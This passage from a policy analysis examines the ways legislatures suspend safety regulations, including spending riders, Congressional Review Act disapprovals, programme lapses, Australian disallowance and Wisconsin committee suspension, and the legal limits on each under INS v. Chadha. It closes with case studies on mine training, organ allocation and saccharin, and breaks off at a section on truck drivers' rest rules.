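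FMCSA did begin a rulemaking in March 2016, when it and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a request for information that comes before any proposal. They asked how common obstructive sleep apnea was among people in safety-sensitive jobs and how it affected safety on roads and railways. They withdrew the notice in August 2017, under a new president. No rule had yet been proposed, though accounts often call this the withdrawal of a proposed rule. In *Evaluation of Safety Sensitive Personnel for Moderate-to-Severe Obstructive Sleep Apnea* (2017), the agencies wrote that they had decided not to issue a proposal "at this time". They still regarded the disorder as a safety concern, but they considered existing safety programmes and a separate FRA rulemaking on fatigue "the appropriate avenues" for dealing with it, as quoted in the Congressional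 Research Service's *Transport Agencies Withdraw Proposed Sleep Apnea Rules*. Safety advocates doubted that these were enough.

The remaining measures were mostly advisory. FMCSA had sent medical examiners a bulletin in January 2015, but the American Academy of Sleep Medicine pointed out that it contained no screening guidelines. The agency said it would consider updating the bulletin with criteria its medical advisers had recommended in August 2016. It also kept endorsing a voluntary fatigue management programme, according to Safety+Health's *FMCSA, FRA withdraw rulemaking on obstructive sleep apnea*.

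The 2013 law probably made little difference while FMCSA intended to write a rule. It mattered more once the agency gave up on one, because any screening criteria it then sent to examiners could only be advisory. Drivers have a fair argument for requiring a rulemaking, because an examiner who refuses a certificate can end a driver's career. But Congress could have kept that requirement and added a deadline for deciding whether to propose a rule. Without a deadline, a change of administration was enough to leave the question unresolved, as it had been in 2013.

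### A disapproval resolution

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect. A "major" rule, generally one with an annual effect on the economy of at least $100 million, must normally also wait 60 days. This automatic pause gives Congress time to review it.

Members then have 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The Act's main advantage is its fast track in the Senate. If the committee has not reported the resolution after 20 days, 30 senators can bring it out by petition. Floor debate lasts at most ten hours, opponents cannot filibuster, and a simple majority decides. These procedures apply for 60 days of Senate session. The House has no equivalent fast track and sets its own terms for each debate. In March 2025 it allowed one hour of debate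 on each of two resolutions against energy standards for walk-in coolers and commercial refrigerators, and waived all procedural objections, according to the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.J. Res. 24* (2025). The president must sign the resolution, or Congress must override a veto.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions that overturn their own agencies' rules, so the procedure is useless much of the time. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, reports in its *CRA Tracker* (2024) that members of Congress targeted 81 rules from January 2023 to July 2024, when a Democrat was president and Congress was divided. The House passed 13 resolutions and the Senate 16, the president vetoed 11, and none became law. One resolution that failed in that period targeted EPA's 2024 changes to its chemical accident programme, the same programme that covered the fertilizer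 dealers.

The procedure works mainly after an election in which one party wins control of Congress and takes the White House from the other. The Act lets a new Congress reopen rules from about the last 60 session days of the old one. In 2017 Republicans used this to cancel 16 rules from the Obama administration, according to Representative Jerrold Nadler, a Democrat, in the Congressional Record's *Midnight Rules Relief Act* (2024). The bill under debate would have let Congress cancel many rules from a president's last year in a single vote. Its sponsor, Representative Andy Biggs, complained that the existing method reaches only a handful of rules out of hundreds.

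A successful disapproval resolution gives the rule "no force or effect", and the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not issue another rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute specifically authorises it. Opponents of the 2024 bill called this ban the "salt the earth" provision. A disapproval resolution cancels the rule rather than suspending it, because no later event brings the rule back.

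Disapproval under the Act also makes it hard to keep a promise of a better rule. The Act does not define "substantially the same" and restricts review by the courts, so an agency drafting a replacement has to guess how different it must be. If a statute had ordered the agency to write the rule by a certain date, the Act gives it one more year from the disapproval, but the agency still has no safe way of knowing what it may write. Some agencies have avoided the subject, as OSHA did with ergonomics after 2001. Until a new rule is written, the law that applied before the cancelled one applies again.

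### A programme that Congress does not renew

Congress gives some programmes a sunset clause, a date on which their legal authority ends unless Congress extends it. Such a programme can stop without anyone voting against it.

The federal government's security rules for chemical plants ended this way. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, sites had to report to the Department of Homeland Security if they held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals. The department identified the high-risk sites, about 3,200 by 2023, and sorted them into four tiers. Each had to write a security plan that met federal performance standards, accept inspections, and have people with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Congress had first authorised the programme for three years in a 2006 spending law, and had extended it many times.

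The last extension ran out in July 2023. Two days before the deadline, the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme. Supporters in the Senate needed unanimous consent to pass the bill in time, but Senator Rand Paul objected, and on July 28 the department lost its power to enforce any of the programme. Ten years earlier, the Senate had passed the sleep apnoea law by unanimous consent. The procedure lets a popular bill pass in days, but it also lets one senator block the bill if its supporters have left it until the final week.

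The regulations stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations after the lapse but no longer bound anyone. Inspectors could visit only by invitation, and the watchlist checks stopped. Because new sites no longer had to report their chemicals, the department's list of high-risk plants began to go out of date. Plants could keep their guards and fences voluntarily, and the department offered free advice. OSHA's process safety standard and EPA's accident programme still applied, but they mainly guard against accidents, not theft or deliberate releases. Only a new statute can end the lapse, and Congress had not passed one by the middle of 2025.

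Not every missed renewal has this effect. Congress often authorises spending on a programme for a few years, lets the authorisation expire, and keeps funding it through annual spending laws, so the programme continues. The chemical security programme stopped because the expiring clause covered the department's legal powers themselves.

### Disallowance by one chamber of parliament

In Australia, the government makes most detailed rules as "legislative instruments", under powers delegated by parliament. The Legislation Act 2003 gives each chamber of the federal parliament a veto over most of them. The government must present a new instrument to both chambers within six sitting days of registering it, or the instrument ceases to have effect. Any member of either chamber then has 15 sitting days to give notice of a motion to disallow it.

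Once a member gives notice of a motion to disallow an instrument, the chamber has another 15 sitting days to deal with it. If the motion passes, the instrument ends at once. If the motion is still pending when the time runs out, the law treats the instrument as disallowed. A government that wants to keep its rule therefore has to bring the motion to a vote and win, whereas in Congress a rule's opponents have to get floor time and enough votes. Parliament sits for only part of the year, so the process can take several months, and the rule normally stays in force during that time.

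Either chamber of Australia's Parliament can disallow a regulation without the consent of the other chamber or the governor-general. This matters most in the Senate, where the governing party usually lacks a majority. In November 2014 the Senate disallowed a regulation that had relaxed duties on financial advisers since July, and the stricter duties in the underlying statute applied again in full. The case concerned consumer protection, not physical safety, but it shows that disallowance can restore a protection as easily as it removes one. It can also do so when the disallowed regulation had replaced an older one, because the older one comes back into force.

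Disallowance cancels an instrument, as a US disapproval resolution does, but it restricts the government much less afterwards. For six months nobody may make an instrument that is the same in substance, unless the chamber that disallowed the original agrees. After that the government can make it again, though the chamber can also disallow it again. The minister can also redraft the instrument at once so that it differs in substance, or use the six months to negotiate.

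### Suspension by a committee

Some US states have given a committee of legislators the power to suspend rules. Wisconsin had one of the strongest versions until July 2025, when the state's supreme court struck it down. Its Joint Committee for Review of Administrative Rules has five members from each chamber. After a public hearing, a majority could suspend all or part of a rule already in force without the governor's approval. The grounds ranged from a lack of legal authority to "undue hardship".

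The committee then had 30 days to introduce bills in both chambers to support its decision. If one became law, the rule was repealed and the agency could not issue it again without specific authority. If the bills failed, including by the governor's veto, the rule came back into force and the committee could not suspend it again. So inaction by the full legislature eventually restored the rule, the reverse of the Australian default. This could take a long time, because the rule stayed suspended while a bill was pending, which could last until the end of a two-year session. No substitute rule applied during the suspension, only the requirements of the underlying statute. Committees in other states mostly have weaker powers, such as delaying a new rule for a fixed number of days or recording a formal objection.

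### The forms compared

| Form | Who must agree | What stops | What ends it | What applies meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation rider | Both chambers and the president, in a spending law | The agency's spending on the rule | Usually the end of the fiscal year, unless Congress renews it | The rule still binds, and states or private plaintiffs may be able to enforce it |
| Moratorium statute | Both chambers and the president | Whatever kind of rule or enforcement the statute names | A date or condition in the statute | Any substitute in the statute, such as the 1966 pack warning |
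| Rulemaking-only mandate | Both chambers and the president | New requirements made without a rulemaking | A completed rule, with no deadline unless Congress sets one | Older requirements and voluntary guidance |
| Disapproval resolution | Both chambers, by simple majority, and the president | The whole rule, as though it had never taken effect | Nothing: a similar rule needs a new statute | The law as it stood before the rule |
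| Programme lapse | Nobody | Every duty that rests on the expired authority | A new statute | Other laws and voluntary measures |
| Disallowance (Australia) | One chamber, or no one if a motion is left pending | The instrument, from that day | Nothing, but the government may remake it after six months | The underlying statute and any older instrument that revives |
| Committee suspension (Wisconsin, until 2025) | A majority of a ten-member committee | All or part of the rule | Failure of the supporting bills; if one passes, the rule is repealed | The underlying statute |

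## Which forms of suspension are lawful?

Congress may suspend a federal regulation by passing a law, but the Supreme Court settled in 1983 that a single chamber or committee may not do so by its own vote. Two questions remain: how far Congress can go when it suspends a rule through a spending law, and whether state legislatures can give their committees the power to suspend rules, which Congress cannot give its own.

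### The one-chamber veto

From the 1930s, Congress often delegated a decision to an official but kept the power, called the legislative veto, to cancel the decision without passing a new law. Some statutes gave this power to both chambers together, some to one chamber, and some to a committee. The Supreme Court quoted a count of 295 such procedures in 196 statutes enacted between 1932 and 1975, with more than half of the procedures added after 1969.

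The Supreme Court ended the practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. Chadha had stayed in the country after his visa expired, and in 1973 the immigration service began proceedings to deport him. It then suspended the deportation because he would suffer hardship, according to Teaching American History's *INS v. Chadha*. The statute required the service to report such decisions to Congress and let either chamber overrule them. The House overruled this one, and Chadha sued. The Court ruled for him by seven votes to two.

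Chief Justice Burger started from the Constitution's requirement that every bill pass both chambers and go to the president. James Madison had worried that Congress might avoid the president by calling a law a "resolution" or a "vote", so the drafters added a second clause to cover those too. Burger held that whether Congress is making law depends on the effect of its action, whatever Congress calls it. The House had made law when it voted on Chadha, because overruling the Attorney General and making Chadha deportable changed the legal rights and duties of people outside the legislative branch. Without the veto clause, Congress could have forced his deportation only by passing a law, if at all.

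Burger also pointed out that the Constitution lists what one chamber may do alone with binding effect. The House may impeach, and the Senate may try impeachments, confirm appointments and approve treaties. Cancelling an official's decision is not on the list. Once Congress delegates a decision, it must respect the delegation "until that delegation is legislatively altered or revoked".

The majority accepted that the legislative veto was a convenient shortcut but held that it was still unconstitutional. Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha* summarises Justice White's dissent, which found this approach too formal for a modern government that needs flexibility to keep the branches in balance. Justice Powell agreed that Chadha should win, but only because the House had acted like a court in judging one man's case. He warned that the majority's reasoning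 would apparently invalidate every legislative veto, a provision Congress had put in hundreds of statutes.

Burger's test covers the suspension of a safety rule. If a rule requires a factory to fit a guard to a machine, suspending the rule changes the factory's duties, so Congress can suspend it only by passing a law. A disapproval resolution under the Congressional Review Act passes the test because it goes to the president. Congress can also require an agency to report a decision and wait before acting on it, since the decision stands unless Congress passes a law. The Court left a report-and-wait clause in place in the statute at issue in Chadha. The six-month wait that the 1970 cigarette act imposed on the Federal Trade Commission worked the same way.

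The president cannot repeal part of a statute alone either. Congress once let presidents cancel individual items of new spending and certain tax benefits after signing them into law. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Clinton v. City of New York*. According to the summary in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*, the Court held that cancelling part of a statute amounts to repealing it, and a repeal must follow the same steps as any other law.

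Committees still control some agency decisions informally. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Controls of Agency Decisions* describes agencies that seek a committee's approval before they move money within an account. An agency that refuses to seek approval breaks no valid law, but it has to ask the same committee for next year's budget. A committee can also get a safety rule delayed this way, as happened with the Federal Trade Commission's cigarette rule in 1964.

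### Suspending the law through a spending act

A limitation rider normally stops an agency's spending but leaves the underlying duty in force. Congress can also use a spending act to suspend the duty itself, and courts have had to decide which it meant.

*United States v. Dickerson* (1940) concerned a duty of the government itself. A 1922 statute promised an allowance to honourably discharged servicemen who re-enlisted within three months. In 1933 Congress declared the allowance "hereby suspended" for a year, and repeated the suspension for the next three fiscal years. For fiscal 1938 and 1939 it instead provided that no money in "this or any other Act" would be available for the allowance, notwithstanding the 1922 statute. Dickerson re-enlisted in July 1938, the day after his discharge, and sued for his $75 allowance.

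The Court of Claims ruled for him because, in its view, Congress had restricted the money without suspending the promise. The Supreme Court reversed, with four justices disagreeing. Justice Murphy wrote that Congress could suspend the allowance "by an amendment to an appropriation bill, or otherwise". He found no settled meaning in the new wording, so he turned to the debates. There, the members in charge of the amendment had described it as continuing the earlier suspension. Presiding officers in both chambers had ruled the fiscal 1939 clause out of order as legislation in a spending bill, but a conference committee put it into the final text, and the Court enforced it.

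*Dickerson* supports the argument that a rider suspended a duty as well as the money, but it is a weak guide to safety rules. The only duty in the case was the government's duty to pay, so a ban on paying suspended all of it. A safety rule binds private firms, which can comply whether or not the agency has money to check.

*Robertson v. Seattle Audubon Society* (1992) is closer, because Congress changed environmental duties for a year. Environmental groups had sued to stop logging in the old forests of Oregon and Washington where the northern spotted owl lives, and one court had halted 163 proposed timber sales. Congress responded with a spending law for fiscal 1990 that ordered federal agencies to offer set amounts of timber for sale and closed certain areas to logging. The law also declared that managing the forests according to those closures would satisfy the statutory requirements at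 issue in two pending lawsuits, which it identified by name and case number.

The appeals court accepted the environmental groups' argument that Congress was telling judges how to decide two cases. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress had changed the law the judges were to apply. Previously, the logging had to comply with provisions of five statutes, including one that forbids killing migratory birds. During the year, an agency could satisfy those provisions by respecting the new closures, even if the logging killed owls. Judges still had to decide whether a particular sale broke the new limits.

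The appeals court had also held that Congress could not change environmental law by implication in a spending act. The Supreme Court has long been reluctant to read a later law as implicitly repealing an earlier one, especially when the later law is a spending act. But Congress can change the law in a spending act if it does so clearly, and the justices found that it had done so here.

*Ancient Forests and the Supreme Court*, a law journal article, describes the decision in its subtitle as a blank check for riders. That is fair with respect to a rider's subject, because the Court limited only how clearly Congress must write. The owl case also shows that a one-year suspension can have permanent effects. The provision expired on September 30, 1990, but timber sold under it stayed subject to its terms until the sales contracts ended, and restoring the old law could not bring back ancient forest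 that had been cut.

Courts have turned this reluctance into two presumptions, according to *Regular Appropriations Acts* (Stiff 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. Judges first presume that a clause in an annual spending act does not change existing rights and duties. If Congress writes clearly enough to overcome that presumption, they next presume that the change lasts only for the fiscal year. To suspend a safety duty for several years through a spending act, Congress therefore has to state explicitly both that the duty is suspended and that the suspension continues beyond the fiscal year.

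### The frozen poultry rider

A dispute over chicken labels shows how these rules apply to a single clause. On August 25, 1995, the Agriculture Department's Food Safety and Inspection Service issued a rule on when sellers could label raw poultry "fresh", due to take effect on August 26, 1996. Although it came from a food safety agency, the rule governed labeling rather than the safety of the meat.

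Congress blocked it in the department's spending law for fiscal 1996. The rider had three parts:

- The department could not use the act's funds to implement or enforce the rule, or to write compliance guidelines for it.
- The rule could take effect only if Congress passed a law directing the department to issue it.
- Alternatively, it could take effect if the House and Senate agriculture committees both received and approved a revised version.

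The last part was badly drafted as well as legally doubtful, because it made the August rule depend on the approval of a different rule. President Clinton signed the act and asked the Justice Department whether the rider was valid. The department answered on June 4 in *Severability and Duration of Appropriations Rider Concerning Frozen Poultry Regulations* (1996).

The committee-approval clause failed under *Chadha* because it would have let two committees put a binding rule into force without the rest of Congress or the president. Congress has wide power to grant or refuse money, but the department concluded that Congress may not use that power to bypass the steps for making law.

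The department then had to decide whether the rest of the rider was still valid. Under the Supreme Court's test, an invalid clause does not invalidate the rest of a law unless Congress would clearly not have passed the rest without it. The ban on spending made sense by itself, and nothing in its text depended on committee approval. The senators had mostly argued about the merits of the poultry rule, and the department found no sign that they would have dropped the ban without the committees' role. So the first two parts remained valid. This made the suspension harder to end during that year, because the department could no longer lift it by satisfying two committees and needed a new law.

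It was harder to decide how long the ban lasted. The spending ban covered only funds in "this Act", so it ended with the fiscal year. But the second part, which said the rule "shall take effect only if" Congress legislated, could be read as permanent. Senator Thad Cochran, who sponsored the rider, said shortly before the Senate's final vote that the rule would "never go into effect" until its conditions were met. The Justice Department gave this remark little weight because the House had already voted by then, and because Cochran had earlier denied that he was putting legislation into a spending bill, which would have invited a point of order. The clause also lacked a word of permanence such as "hereafter".

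The one good argument that the clause outlasted the fiscal year was that the rule was not due to start until late August, so a clause that expired with the year would have delayed it by only 36 days. The Justice Department replied that the clause still had a use, because Congress could have ordered the rule into force at any time during the year. It concluded that the whole rider expired at the end of fiscal 1996.

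No court tested this opinion, which is the executive branch's own legal advice, but its reasoning is still a usable way to tell lawful end conditions from unlawful ones. Congress may suspend a rule until an agency issues a replacement, because Congress sets that condition by law and then takes no further part. It may not suspend a rule until one of its committees is satisfied with the replacement.

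### Wisconsin strikes down committee suspension

*Chadha* does not decide what a state legislature may do, because states have their own constitutions. Wisconsin's courts used to allow the legislature's rules committee to suspend regulations. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ended the practice on July 8, 2025, in *Tony Evers v. Howard Marklein*, a case that Governor Evers had brought against the legislature.

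The committee's powers had grown over almost 60 years. In 1966 the legislature let it suspend a rule once, after a public hearing. In 1979 it gained the power to object to a rule before the agency issued it. Two laws passed in the 2017–18 session removed most of the limits. The committee could now object to a proposed rule indefinitely, which blocked the rule unless the legislature passed a law to allow it. It could also suspend an existing rule any number of times. It needed only a majority of a quorum to act, so four members, or 3% of the legislature, could stop a rule.

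The case involved two rules. The first, from a licensing board, banned counsellors and therapists from practising conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The committee objected to the ban and later suspended it, by six votes to four, after a hearing at which two people asked for the suspension and 20 supported the rule. This kept the ban out of force for about three years. The second rule updated the state's commercial building code, which covers matters such as fire safety. The agency finished its work on the update in May 2023. The committee objected indefinitely that September, and the update was still blocked when the court ruled.

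Chief Justice Karofsky, writing for four of the seven justices, adopted the *Chadha* test and struck down all five of the committee's powers. She held that even the automatic pause of 30 to 60 days before an agency could publish a rule was unconstitutional, because it changed what people outside the legislature could do. The majority had to overrule two of the court's earlier decisions. In 1992 the court had allowed the committee to suspend for three months a rule that let employers pay some migrant workers less than the minimum wage. In 2020 it had reasoned that if one three-month suspension was lawful, two were as well. Karofsky answered that the constitution makes no exception for temporary departures from the lawmaking process.

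Justice Hagedorn agreed that the committee had unlawfully blocked the building code, so five of the seven justices supported that result. He relied on the 1992 decision, because the committee's objection was indefinite and never required a vote of the full legislature. He would have gone no further, and he thought the majority had contradicted itself. It treated rulemaking as executive work that the legislature could not obstruct when it protected an agency's power to issue a rule, but it treated the rule as law when it held that suspending one was lawmaking.

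Justices Ziegler and Rebecca Grassl Bradley dissented. Ziegler argued that if changing legal duties always requires both chambers and the governor, agencies may not write regulations either. Bradley thought the constitution forbids the legislature to delegate its lawmaking power to agencies. But since the court allows it, she saw no principled reason to keep the delegation and throw out the conditions the legislature had attached.

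The usual reply is that an agency acts under a statute that both chambers passed and the governor could veto, and that a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute. This only partly answers Bradley's point, because the committee's powers also came from statutes, which limited it to seven grounds. The better answer, from *Chadha*, is that a legislature can let an agency carry out a law but cannot pass a statute letting a few of its own members change the law afterwards. Which argument persuades a judge depends largely on whether the judge sees suspending a rule as making law or as supervising an agency.

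State courts have split on how much control legislatures may have over agency rules. Karofsky cited decisions from New Jersey, West Virginia and Missouri that restrict it, while Ziegler pointed to Idaho, whose supreme court in 1990 adopted the reasoning of Justice White's *Chadha* dissent. In Wisconsin, the governor told agencies to send their rules for publication without waiting for legislative review. The publishing office soon reported receiving 27 rules, 13 of which legislators had not yet reviewed, according to Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues*.

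### Illinois and its frontier AI law

An Illinois statute still gives a legislative committee, the Joint Committee on Administrative Rules, the power to block regulations. The Wisconsin ruling does not bind Illinois courts, which would have to apply their own constitution and could follow either Wisconsin or Idaho.

If the committee's powers stand, they could affect the state's frontier AI law only through the regulations that an agency writes under it, because the committee cannot suspend the statute itself. A statutory duty that applies without regulations would bind frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, even if the committee blocked every rule on the subject. The agency could still publish guidance on how it interprets that duty.

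The committee would have much more power over anything the legislature left to rulemaking. If a duty began only once an agency had issued regulations, the committee could keep it from ever starting by blocking them. It could do the same to a requirement for outside assessment if nobody could qualify as an assessor until the agency had set the standards. The committee could also block a regulation that would weaken the law, such as one that narrowed the group of companies the law covers. A developer or agency that lost out could challenge the committee's power in court, using the Wisconsin decision as a model.

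### What one legislature cannot promise the next

A legislature that suspends a safety rule often promises that the rule will return on a certain date or once the agency has written a better one. No ordinary statute can guarantee this, because a later legislature has the same lawmaking power and can amend or repeal the statute. *Chadha* restricts how Congress can change a law, but Congress remains free to do so.

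A legislature can undo the limits it sets on suspensions. Wisconsin's 1966 legislature promised that its rules committee could suspend a rule only once, and the 2017–18 legislature removed that limit. Congress let its moratorium on cigarette warnings expire in 1969 and imposed a new one on the same agency the next year. A clause forbidding extensions would not stop Congress either, because Congress could repeal it in the same law that extended the suspension.

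The principle also protects safety rules, since no legislature can make a suspension permanent. The poultry rider allowed the rule to take effect if Congress passed a law ordering it, but Congress could have passed such a law without the clause. A new majority can likewise end any suspension early by passing a law.

A legislature can decide whether a rule's supporters or its opponents will need a new law. If a suspension has a fixed end date, opponents must get a law through both chambers and past the president to extend it. If it has no end date or end condition, supporters need a new law to end it. A legislature can also create contracts that outlast the suspension, as happened with the owl forest timber sales, and a later legislature that breaks them may have to pay compensation.

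A constitution binds later legislatures, so Wisconsin's legislature could not restore its committee's powers by passing the old statute again. It would need either a constitutional amendment or for the state supreme court to overrule its 2025 decision, as it had overruled its decisions of 1992 and 2020.

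## What happened to safety rules that legislatures suspended?

No legislature can bind the next one to bring a suspended rule back, so past cases are the best guide to whether suspended rules return. This section covers six American cases that agencies and researchers documented well enough to trace from suspension to outcome. They are not a representative sample, because long disputes leave more records than quiet ones. Copeland found a quiet one in the spending law for fiscal 1999, which forbade the Interior Department to publish a rule on tribal casinos before March 31, 1999. The department published it on April 12, and Congress did not renew the restriction. The six cases can help explain how suspensions end, but they cannot show how often one ends well.

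### The case for suspending a rule

Sometimes the law forces an agency to impose a restriction it considers unnecessary. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any additive in processed food found to cause cancer in people or laboratory animals. Chemists could then detect about one part in a million. By the 1990s they could detect about one part in a quadrillion, according to *Using Appropriations Riders to Curb Regulatory Excess* (Wilson and Shanahan, 1995), a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The ban therefore covered traces a billion times smaller, and a court had ordered EPA to eliminate dozens of pesticides that the agency considered safe at low levels. EPA could not change the statute, so only Congress could provide relief.

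An agency may also bypass the procedure that is supposed to catch its mistakes, as OSHA did when it narrowed the retail exemption by memo. Some rules cost billions of dollars even though no elected official voted for them. Wilson and Shanahan cited OSHA's own estimate that its planned ergonomics standard would cost $4 billion a year. They called riders "an imperfect solution" but defended them as temporary relief that would also push a reluctant administration to negotiate.

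A better argument for suspending a rule is that it can prevent waste. A firm that rebuilds a production line to meet a rule cannot get its money back if the agency drops the rule two years later. If a rule is likely to change soon, a short pause saves firms from paying for compliance twice.

### The case against

Reinstating a safety rule does not reverse injuries that happened while it was suspended, such as the loss of a hand. The injured workers also had no vote on the suspension.

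Opponents also object to Congress's use of riders. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argues in its list *2016 Anti-Environmental Budget Riders* (2016) that riders get less scrutiny than ordinary bills, let their sponsors avoid responsibility, and are harder to veto because the president would have to reject the rest of the bill too. Copeland quotes a similar complaint from William Buzbee of the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. Buzbee wrote in 2005 that riders often appear without announcement or an open sponsor, so the public seldom hears of them in time to organise.

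An end condition can also be so demanding that nobody will meet it. According to NRDC, a House spending bill for fiscal 2017 would have kept the federal housing department from updating its flood standards for publicly funded buildings until it had mapped every floodplain in the United States.

Much of the disagreement is over how long a suspension lasts. Suppose a rule gives the public a net benefit of B a year, and the legislature suspends it for T years to get a replacement worth B + g a year. The public loses T × B during the suspension and then gains an extra g a year, so it takes T × B / g years after the replacement takes effect to make up the loss. If the replacement is 10% better, the public needs 20 years to make up for a two-year suspension and 200 years to make up for a 20-year one. If the rule does more harm than good, B is negative and the public gains from every year of suspension.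 A supporter of suspension therefore needs to believe either that the rule does more harm than good or that the replacement will come quickly.

### Training at quarries and gravel pits

In the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, Congress ordered the Labor Department to require safety training for miners. The department's Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) issued the rules in October 1978. The Act required at least 24 hours of training for new surface miners and at least eight hours of refresher training a year for every miner. Operators of small quarries and gravel pits complained that the rules suited bigger, more technical mines and would force some small operators to cut production or close.

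The industry complained to Congress in 1979, and Congress added a rider to the Labor Department's spending law for fiscal 1980. MSHA's *Training and Retraining of Miners Engaged in Shell Dredging* (1999), the notice that eventually replaced the rules for these mines, quotes the rider. It barred MSHA from spending money to "carry out" the Mine Act's training section at any sand, gravel, surface stone, surface clay, colloidal phosphate or surface limestone mine, or in shell dredging. The ban covered about 10,200 sites and 120,000 miners, and the rider set no condition for ending it. Because writing a regulation is also a way of carrying out the section, MSHA could not write a lighter rule for small pits or enforce the one the industry disliked. Congress renewed the rider every year for two decades.

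The training rules stayed on the books, and many operators followed them voluntarily. By 1999 MSHA estimated that 20% of the exempt mines with 20 or more workers were not complying, and 60% of those with five or fewer.

More than 650 miners died in accidents at the exempt mines over those years. From 1993 to 1998, exempt mines accounted for 199 of the 243 deaths at surface metal and nonmetal mines but only 64% of the hours worked. Their death rate per hour was about two and a half times that of the other mines. Mine size explains part of the gap, because mines with fewer than six workers were three times as likely to have a death as those with 20 or more, regardless of training.

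In 1997, 80% of the people killed at exempt mines had not received the required training. MSHA's estimates imply that about half of the exempt mines were out of compliance, and most of those were small, so they employed fewer than half of the miners. Untrained miners therefore seem to have died at a higher rate than trained ones, though employers who skipped training probably skipped other precautions too.

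Deaths at exempt mines rose from 24 in 1993 to 45 in 1997, while demand for stone and gravel was growing. In October 1998 Congress renewed the ban on enforcement but allowed MSHA to write a new rule, which it had to finish by September 30, 1999. Congress also told MSHA to base the rule on a draft due February 1, 1999, from a coalition of producers and unions, including the National Stone Association and the Teamsters. The coalition delivered the draft on time. MSHA held seven public meetings before publishing its proposal in April and four hearings afterward. It issued the final rule on the deadline, and operators had until October 2, 2000, to comply.

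The new rule gave the industry much of the flexibility it had asked for in 1979. A new miner still needed 24 hours of training but could start work after four and complete the rest within 90 days. Operators could write their own training plans without submitting them for approval, and could count short safety talks towards the total. Miners gained the right to training in a language they understood, and the rule also covered construction workers at mine sites. The 1977 Act forbids MSHA to reduce the protection an existing standard provides, so the agency had to explain why the lighter paperwork did not reduce protection.

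MSHA estimated that the rule would cost about $17.9 million a year and prevent about 10 deaths and 557 injuries. That is $1.8 million per death prevented, without counting the injuries prevented. Later research supported the estimate only in part. Monforton and Windsor (2010), in *An impact evaluation of a federal mine safety training regulation*, tracked quarterly counts of nonfatal injuries at 7,998 stone, sand and gravel mines from 1995 to 2006. Permanently disabling injuries fell after the rule, but less severe ones did not, according to HealthDay's *Safety Training Makes for Safer Mining* (2010). Disabling injuries fell by about 41%. The study did not cover deaths, so it does not test MSHA's figure of 10 a year. If that figure is roughly right and would have held in earlier years, the rule would have prevented about 200 deaths during the two-decade suspension. Small operators had a fair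 complaint about the 1978 rules, but MSHA could have addressed it in the early 1980s if Congress had allowed it to.

### Organ allocation

Congress set up a national network in 1984 to match donated organs with patients. A private non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing, has run it under a federal contract since 1986. In the 1990s the network offered most livers first to patients near the donor, then to the surrounding region, and then to the rest of the country, so a patient who could safely wait might get a liver while a sicker one in the next area died.

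On April 2, 1998, the Department of Health and Human Services published a rule requiring the organ transplant network to rewrite its policies so that organs went to the sickest patients first, over as wide an area as practical. The network objected, and smaller transplant centres feared losing organs to a few large hospitals.

Congress delayed the rule four times, always by postponing its effective date. The first delay, in a spending law of May 1, 1998, lasted until October. Congress then postponed the rule for another year and ordered the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academy of Sciences, to study the subject. The rule would take effect at the end of that year, whatever the institute found, unless Congress acted again.

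The institute analysed about 68,000 records of liver patients and reported in July 1999 that sharing livers over wider areas would help the sickest patients. It recommended areas of at least 9 million people. The department revised its rule in October to take account of the study and public comments. In the last weeks of 1999, opponents won two more postponements from Congress, the second for 90 days. The network's existing policies applied until the rule took effect on March 16, 2000.

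Most of the rule survived the 22-month suspension, but the network took far longer than that to carry it out. In 2002 the network began ranking most liver patients by a score that uses blood tests to predict their risk of dying within three months. But patients near the donor mostly kept their priority, and the network did not replace its old regional boundaries for livers until 2020, after patients sued under the rule.

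### Saccharin

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would ban the artificial sweetener saccharin. In a Canadian study, some male rats fed a diet of 5% saccharin had developed bladder tumours, and the Delaney Clause left the agency little choice. Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener on the American market, because the FDA had banned its main rival, cyclamate, a few years earlier. Diabetics and dieters wrote to Congress in large numbers.

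Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act that November, before the FDA had issued a final rule. For 18 months, the act barred the agency from restricting saccharin on the basis of studies it already had, but left it free to act on new evidence. Congress also ordered a study from the National Academy of Sciences and required a label that began "Use of this product may be hazardous to your health".

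The academy reported in 1978 that saccharin was a potential cause of cancer in people, though a weak one. The moratorium lapsed in May 1979, and the FDA did not revive the ban. Congress renewed the moratorium in June 1980 and extended it six more times, the last time to May 2002.

Over those years, large studies of people found no overall increase in bladder cancer among saccharin users. Researchers also worked out why rats were different. In male rats, very high doses of saccharin help form crystals in the urine that damage the bladder, and human urine does not have the chemistry to form them. The FDA withdrew its proposed ban in 1991, the government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000, and Congress repealed the warning label that December.

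Of the six cases, the saccharin moratorium best supports suspension, because the ban would have removed a useful product for no health benefit. Congress did not know that in 1977, and the study it ordered suggested that saccharin was harmful. But the law would have limited the damage if that had been true, because it required a warning label, let the FDA act on new evidence, and expired unless Congress renewed it every few years.

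### Truck drivers' weekly rest

American truck drivers may not drive after working 60 hours in seven days, or 70 in eight. They can reset the count by taking at least 34 consecutive hours off, called a restart. Starting July 1, 2013, FMCSA, the truck safety agency, required the 34 hours to include two periods from 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. and let drivers use the restart only once every 168 hours, or one week.

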